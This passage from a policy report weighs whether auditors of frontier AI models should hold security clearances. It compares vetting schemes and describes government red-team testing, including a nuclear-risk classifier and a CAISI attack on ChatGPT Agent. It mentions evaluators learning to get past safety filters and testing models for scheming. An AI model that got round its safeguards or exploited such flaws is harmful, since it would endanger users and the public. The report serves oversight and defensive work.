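Nonprofits aren't exempt, even though they have no shareholders. Under the rules, one way to deal with foreign influence is to reduce or diversify foreign income, which could affect an audit group that relies on one overseas donor. An organisation based only in London couldn't get a US facility clearance. Britain would have to clear it under British rules, and DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* says US companies must confirm a foreign firm's clearance through the two governments.

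More than 12,500 facilities hold a clearance, and DCSA has over 470 staff to oversee them, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). DCSA normally reviews each facility every 12 or 18 months. Small organisations don't always need to build their own secure rooms and computer systems. NISPPAC (2026), a public report from the committee that advises the government on industrial security, describes an arrangement that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems. Audit groups might be able to do the same, but they would still need the clearances.

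### Clearances in the United Kingdom

British vetting has more steps below the top level. Employers can do the Baseline Personnel Security Standard check themselves. It is not a formal clearance, and it covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. A Counter-Terrorist Check is for people who work near public figures or have access to certain sensitive sites and information.

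The Security Check (SC) allows regular access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret. It adds a fuller search of criminal records, a credit check and a search of the files of MI5, the domestic security service. Developed Vetting (DV) is for people who need frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. A vetting officer interviews the applicant at length about family, relationships, money, alcohol, drugs and political views. The officer also examines their finances in detail and speaks to people who know the applicant. DV resembles a US Top Secret investigation but relies more heavily on the long interview.

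In the United Kingdom, as in the United States, people can't apply for a clearance themselves. A government department or an approved company sponsors them, and United Kingdom Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, carries out most of the checks. Companies that hold classified material on their own premises need a separate facility clearance.

The two countries treat foreigners very differently. Britain has no general rule reserving clearances for its citizens, though it reserves some posts for them. Eligibility usually depends on how long the applicant has lived in the country, because officials can't easily check what someone did abroad. As a guide, they look for about five years' residence for SC and ten for DV. A French researcher who had lived in London for six years could plausibly get SC, while a British citizen who had just returned from ten years in Singapore might have trouble.

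In the United States, non-citizens don't qualify for a clearance, however long they have lived there. They can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization, which gives access to information classified up to Secret for a single project and ends when the project does. DCSA requires the same level of investigation for it as for Top Secret, along with official approval to disclose the information to a foreigner. The authorisation doesn't cover the nuclear secrets that an auditor might most need to check. Walsh and colleagues point out that dual citizenship doesn't disqualify an American applicant, whichever other country is involved, and that the national guidelines don't require anyone to give up a foreign passport.

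### Nuclear secrets that nobody classified

Most classified information is secret because an official decided it should be. The US government can classify information this way only if it owns, produced or controls it, so a private auditor's findings normally stay outside the system. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons.

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which still applies, kept it with changes. The category covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data or how. Lawyers often call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the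 moment it exists. The Energy Department holds that this includes information from private people who have never worked for the government.

Access to Restricted Data requires a separate decision. The Energy Department has its own procedure under the Act, set out in the eCFR, and its own clearances, called L and Q. An L clearance requires the same level of investigation as Secret, and a Q the same as Top Secret. Some arrangements for limiting a foreign owner's influence over a company also require the department's agreement before the company can see Restricted Data.

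An uncleared auditor might ask a model about nuclear weapons to see whether it refuses, and get a detailed technical answer. The auditor can't tell whether the answer is right. The safeguard has failed even if the answer is wrong, though the text may then be useless to anyone building a weapon. If the answer is right, the auditor may now hold Restricted Data, even though no official was involved and the model may have used only public sources. A cleared expert could judge the answer but couldn't tell the auditor which parts were correct, because confirming classified information also discloses it.

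The developer's servers probably also log the conversation, the auditor's laptop may back it up automatically, and a colleague may open it in a shared folder the next morning. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to pass on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Seeing an unexpected answer clearly falls far short of that, but publishing the answer or sending it to an overseas colleague for a second opinion would be much riskier.

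It is unclear whether the government can use the Act to stop private people from publishing Restricted Data that they worked out for themselves. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided the question. It is even less certain how the Act applies to text that a machine produces.

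An uncleared auditor would be wise to agree on a procedure with the developer before asking any nuclear questions. If the model gives a worrying answer, it is sensible to stop that line of questioning, make no more copies, avoid comparing the answer with other sources, and get advice from a lawyer or the Energy Department. It is safer to test only whether the model refuses, and to let cleared government staff judge the accuracy of its answers.

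Restricted Data is the part of the clearance system that comes closest to covering hazardous findings, because information falls under it based on subject, regardless of who discovered it. No comparable category exists for biology or hacking. If an auditor gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, that explanation doesn't automatically become classified, even though it might be used to kill as many people as a nuclear weapon could.

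### What a clearance doesn't do

A security clearance isn't evidence of professional skill. None of the 13 guidelines covers it, so an auditor could hold a Top Secret clearance without knowing how to test an AI model. Nor do the guidelines cover independence from a developer. Adjudicators may count a large stake in a foreign business against an applicant, but they aren't looking for someone who owns shares in OpenAI or hopes to work there.

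A clearance also gives no right of access to a private company's systems, because the government uses clearances to control who may see its own secrets. Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, the developer decides who may see its weights, logs and test results, and it can turn away an auditor who holds a clearance.

The nondisclosure agreement that comes with a clearance protects only classified information, and most hazardous findings aren't classified. An auditor who posted a working way around a model's safeguards might break a contract with the developer, but wouldn't normally break the agreement. A careless auditor could still lose the clearance, and with it a career, because the guideline on protected information also covers private companies' confidential material. A clearance therefore gives auditors an extra reason to be careful even with findings the agreement doesn't cover.

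A clearance also doesn't guarantee that a person will keep secrets. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance as a contractor for the National Security Agency when he copied a huge number of files and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, also had one when he posted military secrets to a chat group on Discord. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow.

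These cases show that vetting alone can't prevent every leak. Snowden and Teixeira could both open files they had no need to read, because their computer systems didn't enforce the need-to-know rule. Some of Teixeira's superiors had also noticed him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job, and didn't report everything they saw. The cases can't be used to estimate how often cleared people leak, because the public hears about the major leaks and not about the millions of people who never leak anything.

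GAO says that most security violations involve "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified computer system. DCSA documented 815 security violations at cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025. Contractors report most violations themselves, so others probably went unnoticed or unreported. A background investigation is better at finding disloyalty or debt than at predicting who will attach the wrong file to an email. An auditor could easily expose a hazardous finding through the same kind of mistake.

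### People who handle dangerous pathogens

US law requires a lighter check for people who work with certain dangerous germs and toxins, which regulators call "select agents". Congress created the check after anthrax letters sent to politicians and journalists killed five people in 2001. Select agents are dangerous because of what a person could do with them, whether or not anything about them is secret. In that respect, hazardous findings are more like select agents than like classified files.

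The scientist's laboratory must register with the government and state that the scientist needs access. The scientist then sends the FBI a form and fingerprints for a security risk assessment. The FBI searches criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases for any of a set list of disqualifying facts, and either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture grants or refuses access. Approval lasts up to three years.

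The law excludes several groups of people, including:

- anyone facing charges for, or convicted of, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives and unlawful users of controlled drugs
- people whom a court or similar body has committed to a mental institution
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- foreigners who are in the country unlawfully, and citizens of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents

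Officials can also refuse anyone they reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism or of acting as an agent of a foreign power. Most other foreign scientists can get approval, which matters a lot in a field as international as biology.

The assessment is mostly a search for listed facts, so it usually takes weeks rather than months. Nobody interviews neighbours or judges the applicant's life as a whole. This makes the process more predictable, but a troubled or angry person with a clean record will pass. For the most dangerous biological agents, such as the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, the laboratory must therefore assess the person's suitability before giving access and keep watching for warning signs afterwards.

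The anthrax case shows that more thorough vetting can still fail. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence, and some scientists still doubt it. A panel of behavioural experts later reported that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from the Secret clearance he held if the officials responsible for his access had known about it.

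### Workers at nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the rules for checking workers at US nuclear plants, but the plant's operator carries out the checks and decides whom to approve. Anyone who wants to enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort must show that they are trustworthy and reliable. The operator checks the person's identity, work history, credit history and reputation, and uses their fingerprints to get a criminal history from the FBI. The person also takes a psychological assessment and drug and alcohol tests.

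The checks continue after the first day. Workers face random drug tests and must report arrests, and supervisors and colleagues learn to look for changes in behaviour that might signal a problem. Operators also repeat parts of the background check every few years. People who haven't passed the checks can still go in with an escort. Escorted access would be useful in an audit, where an expert might need to see something sensitive only once.

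Foreigners are eligible, though the operator must confirm their immigration status. Operators also share vetting records, because thousands of contract workers travel from plant to plant to help with refuelling and it would be wasteful to repeat the full vetting at each one. A shared record of who has passed a check would also save time for auditors who examine several AI developers in a year, as long as a developer couldn't use it to blacklist an auditor who had embarrassed the company.

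### The schemes compared

Times without a number of days are typical rather than official.

| Scheme | What it checks | Who decides | Time taken | Who is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Secret clearance | Loyalty, foreign ties, money, drugs, crime, conduct | Government adjudicator | 197 days on average for contractors' staff | Non-citizens; anyone without a sponsor; people whose history raises serious doubts |
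| US Top Secret clearance | The same, in more depth | Government adjudicator | 243 days on average for contractors' staff | The same |
| US facility clearance | Ownership, foreign influence, senior managers, business record | DCSA, in most cases | Varies; 20 days to submit the papers, then a review | Organisations that are foreign or lack a sponsor; those with foreign influence that no agreement can offset |
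| UK Security Check | Criminal record, credit, MI5 files | Government vetting officials | Weeks | Often people with less than about five years' UK residence |
| UK Developed Vetting | The same, plus a long interview, detailed finances and referees | Government vetting officials | Months | Often people with less than about ten years' UK residence |
| FBI security risk assessment | A list of disqualifying facts | Health or agriculture officials, using the FBI's results | Weeks | People on the list, including citizens of some countries |
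| Nuclear plant access | Identity, work, credit, crime, psychology, drugs and alcohol | Plant operator, under federal rules | Days to weeks | Anyone the operator doesn't find trustworthy and reliable |

For AI audits, who decides may matter more than how thorough the check is. If developers vetted auditors as plant operators vet workers, a company could reject a critic and call it a security decision. Letting auditors appeal to someone outside the company would reduce this risk. The pathogen scheme largely avoids it because government officials apply a published list, although the laboratory still has to request access for the scientist. However, checking someone against a list of past offences reveals little about whether they will be discreet.

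The nuclear scheme is better for detecting problems that develop over time, but it depends on colleagues seeing one another every day. It could work for an evaluator embedded in a developer's office for four months, though it would be much harder to apply to a university researcher who tests the model from home.

Lighter vetting also has to be complete before access begins. In October 2026 Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* described a government audit of the checks on US airport workers. Some workers had received security badges before their background checks were complete. Screeners had relied on inaccurate identity information, and some workers were missing from the FBI system that monitors for new criminal records. An AI developer rushing to finish an audit before a launch would also be tempted to grant access before the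 checks were complete.

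## Which audits would need cleared auditors, and what would the requirement cost?

Stein and colleagues studied whether public or private bodies should audit advanced AI. They recommend that policymakers require security clearances for grey-box and white-box audits of highly capable models, because an audit that finds flaws in such a model may reveal ways to misuse it.

The recommendation is a single sentence near the end of a long paper, which gives no separate argument for it. The paper doesn't set a threshold for "highly capable", specify a level of clearance, identify who would sponsor the auditors, or explain why lighter vetting wouldn't be enough. Most of the paper is about how much auditing a government should do itself. Its only evidence that bears on clearances is a comparison of AI with industries where governments already control audits closely.

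### Nine industries compared

They studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Eight are American: accounting, aviation, medical software, ratings of financial securities, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms. For each one, they worked out who writes the audit methods, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They also rated the industry low, medium or high on seven factors. Four of these make up what they call "criticality":

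- the harm that outsiders would suffer if something went wrong
- how uncertain the risks are
- how much it costs to check a company's claims
- the harm that could follow from unauthorised use of the information an auditor needs

The other three factors are how far a few companies dominate the market, how rare the auditors' skills are, and how much attention the public pays to the risks.

Government bodies tended to do more auditing where criticality and market concentration were high. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. They would leave governance audits, most security audits and simple black-box tests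 to private auditors under public supervision.

To compare the industries, they scored each low rating as 1, each medium as 2 and each high as 3, then averaged all the factors. The last column below averages only the four criticality factors in the same way, using the ratings in their appendix.

| Industry | Average of all factors | Average of criticality factors |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 2.5 |
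| Aviation | 2.43 | 2.5 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| Accounting | 1.43 | 1.5 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | 1.5 to 3.0 |

The nuclear score leaves out one of the seven factors. Including it would lower the score to 2.57, which is still the highest of the nine.

The range for AI is too wide to settle much, including whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear power. At the low end, AI scores only a little higher than accounting, and at the high end it scores higher than nuclear cybersecurity. On criticality alone, it could score anywhere from the same as accounting to the maximum.

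The sensitivity of information is the factor most relevant to clearances, but the evidence on it is especially weak. Stein and colleagues rated it by the strictest rules that governments already impose on an industry's information. AI scores low by this measure because few rules restricted AI information in 2024, though Stein and colleagues think the right rating could be high for some audits. The measure also doesn't predict who does the auditing. In their appendix, they rate information about medical software as low in sensitivity, yet the Food and Drug Administration audits that industry directly. They rate information about radio devices as high, yet private auditors do most of the work there.

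Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe who audits in each industry but don't measure how well the audits work. They assume that oversight is effective when the auditor suits the industry's conditions. They also didn't compare cleared auditors with uncleared ones, so the study can't show whether clearances prevent leaks or make audits worse.

### Audits the rule would cover

Taken literally, the proposal would apply to some common types of audit and not others.

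| Audit | Typical access | Clearance required? |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Documents and interviews | No |
| Standard test questions | Black-box | No |
| Long adversarial tests by weapons or hacking experts | Black-box or grey-box | Depends on the access |
| Adversarial tests that use a model's internals or retrain it | Grey-box or white-box | Yes, if the model is highly capable |
| Embedded evaluation | Some internal systems, often including the model's internals | Usually yes, if the model is highly capable |

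In the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, the requirement would start at AAL-2, two levels below the one where they mention clearances.

In the long adversarial tests, specialists in biological, chemical or nuclear threats question a model for weeks to see what harmful help it will give. These specialists are probably the auditors most likely to find a biological misuse pathway. However, Stein and colleagues' appendix lists the access these tests need as black-box or grey-box, followed by a question mark. If the specialists have only black-box access, they need no clearance, however dangerous their findings are.

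The rule would also cover more people over time. It would now affect a few small teams, but it could soon require hundreds of clearances. Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many staff an audit needs. Their estimates suggest that within one to three years, if the risks proved high, each of the most demanding kinds of model test could need 10 to 100 people working full-time for a month. Evaluators are also asking for deeper access. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that without it, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about whether developers can keep control of their models.

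### The case for requiring clearances

An auditor with deep access could misuse the model itself as well as what they learn about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes a malicious evaluator asking a version of the model without safeguards for help with a cyberattack. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety filters also learns how to get past them. The paper calls leaks by evaluators unlikely and suggests managing the risk with contracts, restricted accounts and personnel screening. But if the model is dangerous enough, one dishonest evaluator could do great harm. An ordinary employer can't search intelligence files or question an applicant's neighbours, and may never learn that a recruit owes money to someone connected to a foreign government.

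Auditors are also attractive targets for spies. Hurel and colleagues list exploitation by state-sponsored groups as a risk of giving outsiders access. Several audit groups work for more than one developer, so a spy who recruited one auditor could learn the weaknesses of several companies' models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how an unauthorised group used a contractor's access in April 2026 to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was offering to only a few organisations. A background check would have prevented this only if the contractor was dishonest, since it does little to stop someone from losing a password.

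A developer can reasonably choose whom to trust with its own secrets, but a leaked misuse pathway endangers the public, and a government check would give the public at least an indirect say in who sees it. The check would also give developers a common standard, so each company wouldn't have to investigate an auditor separately. A cleared auditor could also receive classified information about the threats that a test is supposed to cover.

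These arguments are strongest for a small group of audits in which a finding could help someone kill many people and the developer has no quick fix. They are much weaker for an audit of whether a model deceives its users. That audit might also need white-box access, but leaked results would be of little use to a criminal.

### A smaller pool of experts

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that few outside organisations assess frontier models. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are turning to a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. A clearance requirement would shrink this pool by excluding non-citizens, anyone without a sponsor, and people whose past drug use or foreign ties worry an adjudicator. Others would refuse an investigation of their private lives.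 Each loss matters because, as NPR reports, outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and think of new ways to probe a model.

People who already hold clearances could fill some of the gaps. The Pentagon funds research centres that employ cleared engineers and have secure buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using four of them, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, to check how the government assesses the hacking abilities of frontier models. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients.

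This helps most with hacking, where defence organisations have long experience, and less with scheming, which few people know how to test for. A government could also require clearances for only part of a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests giving general auditors access to policies and financial records, while only technical evaluators see model weights and the results of dangerous-capability tests. The general auditors wouldn't need clearances, but the technical evaluators, who would, are the hardest to replace.

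### What losing testers does to an audit

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 12 people can see an audit's dangerous findings, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking something in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks that year is 0.995^12, or about 94.2%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 5.8%.

Now suppose the same 12 people are looking for a particular flaw in the model, and each has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that all 12 miss it is 0.8^12, or about 7%, so the team has about a 93% chance of finding it.

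The audit's organisers could reduce the risk of a leak by vetting people more carefully or by using fewer of them.

| Team | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people, no extra vetting | 5.8% | 93% |
| 12 people, vetting halves each person's risk | 3.0% | 93% |
| 8 people, vetting halves each person's risk | 2.0% | 83% |
| 6 people, no extra vetting | 3.0% | 74% |
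| 4 people, no extra vetting | 2.0% | 59% |

Cutting the team from 12 people to four lowers the chance of a leak by about 4 percentage points, slightly more than vetting all 12 would, but it raises the chance of missing the flaw from 7% to 41%. A missed flaw is also dangerous, because an attacker may find it after the model's release. For an audit that happens once a year, the smaller team is better only if a leak would do at least about nine times as much harm as a missed flaw.

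So vetting looks better than shrinking the team, as long as it doesn't make too many testers drop out. If a third of the testers can't or won't get a clearance, the remaining eight are as safe as four unvetted people and find far more. If two-thirds drop out, the remaining four have a 1% chance of a leak but find the flaw only 59% of the time. A lighter check that reduced each person's risk by less but kept everyone on the team could easily be the better choice.

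The calculation treats people as independent, which is a simplification. Testers who trained together and use the same methods tend to miss the same things, so 12 similar people would find the flaw less than 93% of the time. This is a reason to want a varied team, and a requirement that favours citizens with defence backgrounds would probably make teams less varied. Leaks aren't independent either. If the team keeps its notes on one server, a single break-in exposes everyone's work, and vetting the team wouldn't prevent that.

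Halving the risk may also be optimistic. Vetting mainly catches people who might leak on purpose or under pressure. If most leaks are accidents, as the government's records of security violations suggest, even perfect vetting would remove less than half the risk. Nobody has published the rate at which AI auditors leak.

### Auditors from other countries

American security clearances are for American citizens, but many AI researchers are from other countries. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a disagreement over a security flaw. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company suspended access for all customers because complying would be difficult. A clearance rule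 for auditors would affect far fewer people, but the episode shows how disruptive it can be to restrict access by nationality once people are already working with a model.

Excluding UK AISI, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 according to Hurel and colleagues, would be especially strange. The United States could avoid this by accepting British clearances, as it already does for some classified work. Allied governments could agree on a similar arrangement for audits, but this wouldn't help a talented Indian or Brazilian researcher whose government hadn't joined.

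Brundage and colleagues note that export controls can already limit what foreign nationals may see, so a clearance requirement wouldn't always exclude anyone new. Keeping foreigners out is part of the purpose when an audit covers nuclear weapons, but it is much harder to justify for biology. US law lets most foreign scientists work with anthrax after a check that takes weeks, so it would be odd to bar the same scientists from reading a chatbot's answers about it.

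Clearance from one country would not be enough for an audit meant to verify an agreement between countries. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits at AAL-4 may need people from several countries. Neither China nor the United States would accept a team chosen by the other's government.

### Eight months for a one-month test

Developers often give outside evaluators little time. *Expanding External Access* reports that the time allowed for tests before release ranges from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The US government has asked for more time. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a framework under which developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

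A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average for contractors' employees. If an auditor applied on the day a month-long test began, the clearance would arrive about seven months after the test ended. The developer would have to delay the release or go ahead without the audit. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not hinder evaluations that matter for safety, and a delay this long would clearly hinder them.

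Governments could clear auditors before they are needed. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms, and sign agreements with them in advance so that they can be appointed quickly. An agency could sponsor clearances for everyone in the pool. But under current rules, contractors are not supposed to build up a reserve of cleared staff, so the government would have to change those rules or sponsor the experts under its own arrangements. It would also have to keep paying for the pool, whose members might wait months between audits.

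A pool of cleared auditors works well for planned tests but would be less useful after an incident. METR finished investigating the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by mid-September, sooner than an average applicant could get even a Secret clearance. A pool also wouldn't help when an audit suddenly needs an unusual specialist. If a tester sees a worrying answer about a rare virus, the few people able to assess it may never have expected to work on AI.

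### Control over who may criticise

Whoever decides which auditors get clearances also influences audit findings. This matters in the United States because evaluators have become a political issue. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing groups too close to the leading developers. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about the dangers of AI. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers.

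An agency could keep out an audit group it disliked by declining to sponsor its staff for clearances, without finding anything wrong with them. The guidelines for judging applicants are public, and applicants who fail can appeal, but someone without a sponsor never gets that far. A clearance also wouldn't address the legitimate part of the critics' complaint, because adjudicators don't check whether an auditor is independent of the company.

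The Federation of American Scientists criticises a recent US government framework for letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both help set the standard for which models the framework covers and apply that standard. It adds that there are no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners", companies that get early access to models. RUSI raises a similar concern about access in general, and asks what recourse people have if they are denied it.

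Leaving the decision to developers also has problems, because a company has an interest in which outsiders see its problems and what its staff tell them. OpenAI recently dismissed three employees, and CNBC reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

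Someone has to decide which auditors to sponsor for clearances, and the best safeguard is to make that decision easy to challenge. The Federation proposes that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners. A government that required clearances could likewise publish standards of skill and independence, promise to sponsor any auditor who meets them, and let an outside body hear complaints. Without such a promise, officials could use the clearance requirement to exclude an inconvenient auditor without giving a reason.

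### A duty to keep quiet

Audits are useful to the public because auditors can examine private information and publish a conclusion that others can trust. But a cleared auditor takes on a lasting duty to protect any classified information they receive, which can make it harder to publish findings on the same subject. Suppose an auditor attends a secret briefing on how foreign hackers work, then finds that a model is good at the same techniques. A public warning about the model might reveal something from the briefing. The auditor may have to ask officials for permission to publish, or may decide it is safer to say nothing.

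Auditors who need a clearance to work might also hesitate to say that officials had ignored a serious warning, even if nothing about the warning was secret. A dispute with the government could lead to the loss of their clearance and end their careers.

This objection has limits because the duty covers only classified information, so a cleared auditor who never receives any is as free to speak as before. Many auditors already have limited freedom to speak. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on private information. An audit group could also divide the work, with cleared members checking the model against classified information and uncleared members writing the public report from evidence that was never secret. That requires a larger team, and its best-informed members might have little part in the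 report.

### Why the fit depends on who runs the audit

A clearance requirement for private audits would put auditors through a check designed for state secrets, but their findings would usually remain unclassified. The developer could email the findings to a supplier without breaking any secrecy law, and its own employees could read them without a clearance. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) points out that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. If a finding is so dangerous that the auditor needs a clearance, it makes little sense to let a new engineer at the company read it after an ordinary background check.

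Extending the clearance requirement to the developer's staff would be consistent, but it would subject the people who build and repair the models to the citizenship rules and long waits. A flaw could remain for longer because the best person to fix it wasn't allowed to know about it.

Most of these difficulties disappear when the government runs the test. An agency can sponsor the auditors because it needs them for its own work. It can classify the results if it controls them and they meet the usual legal conditions, so that the auditors' duty of secrecy covers the findings. It can also give the auditors classified information to test against, which is the best reason to have a clearance. Stein and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which public bodies or auditors appointed by them carry out the most critical tests, and their sentence about clearances is reasonable in that setting.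 If the requirement applied to every private group that looks inside a capable model, it would mostly just add a slow and expensive background check.

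## How do governments test AI models in classified settings?

Government staff in the United States and the United Kingdom already test frontier models, sometimes on classified systems. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has checked whether Anthropic's models reveal dangerous nuclear information. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a classified test of hacking ability. In Britain, UK AISI tests frontier models. Who can see the results differs widely across the four arrangements.

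| Arrangement | Who sees the raw results | What the developer is told | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic | Government nuclear specialists | Warning signs to look for, and whether its filter labels test questions correctly | That the tests took place, and how well the filter scored |
| CAISSI | Its own testers, and sometimes experts from other agencies | Full details of flaws in at least one unclassified case | Some reports until June 2026, and very little since |
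| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and the agencies that work with it | Whatever officials consider appropriate | The text of the order, but not the threshold, the framework or any results |
| UK AISI | Its own testers, and often the developer | Detailed reports of weaknesses | Summaries and some scores, without working attacks |

### Nuclear secrets and an unclassified filter

The NNSA began adversarial tests of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

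Anthropic couldn't have run these tests alone, because most of the facts needed to check a model's answers about weapon design are Restricted Data. Bringing the model into a secure environment also means that any secret information it produces appears on a system approved to hold it.

Neither side has published what the testers found. That left Anthropic with a practical problem, since the engineers who build its safeguards need to know what to guard against. Anthropic describes how the two organisations got round it after a year of testing:

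1. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that it could share with the company.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories much as an email filter sorts out spam.
3. Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial test questions, based on examples from the NNSA, and ran them through the filter.
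4. The NNSA checked whether the filter had labelled them correctly. Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

Using artificial questions meant that Anthropic didn't have to show the government its customers' conversations, and the NNSA didn't have to explain the secrets behind its judgements. An official can label a question "harmful" without saying what a correct answer would contain.

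In preliminary tests, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the questions were harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful questions that the filter missed account for all of its errors, which were 3.8% of the total. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 questions, so perhaps 80 were harmless. This is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless questions would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of 80.

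Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because most people who ask about nuclear topics mean no harm. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations are harmful and the filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

When Anthropic tried the filter on a share of its real traffic, news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the filter flagged some of their conversations. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying questions and didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the filter works well in real use but gives no error rates for it.

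Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, the filter has nothing to protect. She may underestimate what a model can do with public material. Howard Morland based his hydrogen bomb article on public sources and interviews, and a model is trained on far more text than he had read. But Khlaaf's objection is hard to dismiss, because the test results that could answer it are secret. The public can't tell whether the NNSA's testers got nothing useful out of Claude in a year, which would mean the filter guards against a small risk, or got a lot, which would make the filter very important.

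The partnership shows that a classified finding can lead to an unclassified safeguard. Cleared staff did the work that required classified information, and Anthropic's engineers could do the rest from the shareable list. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The method suits weaknesses that a list of warning signs can describe, but it would help less if engineers needed to see the exact exchange that went wrong before they could fix the model.

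### The Commerce Department's testers

CAISI covers more subjects than the NNSA, including hacking, biology and chemistry. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

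The developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, though NIST doesn't say how many evaluations were done there or what clearances the testers held. CAISI can therefore bring in cleared specialists for a nuclear question and use ordinary technical staff for much of the rest.

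A case from July 2025 shows what a developer can learn when nothing is classified. CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then built an attack that worked about half the time. They immediately told OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI made the case public that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

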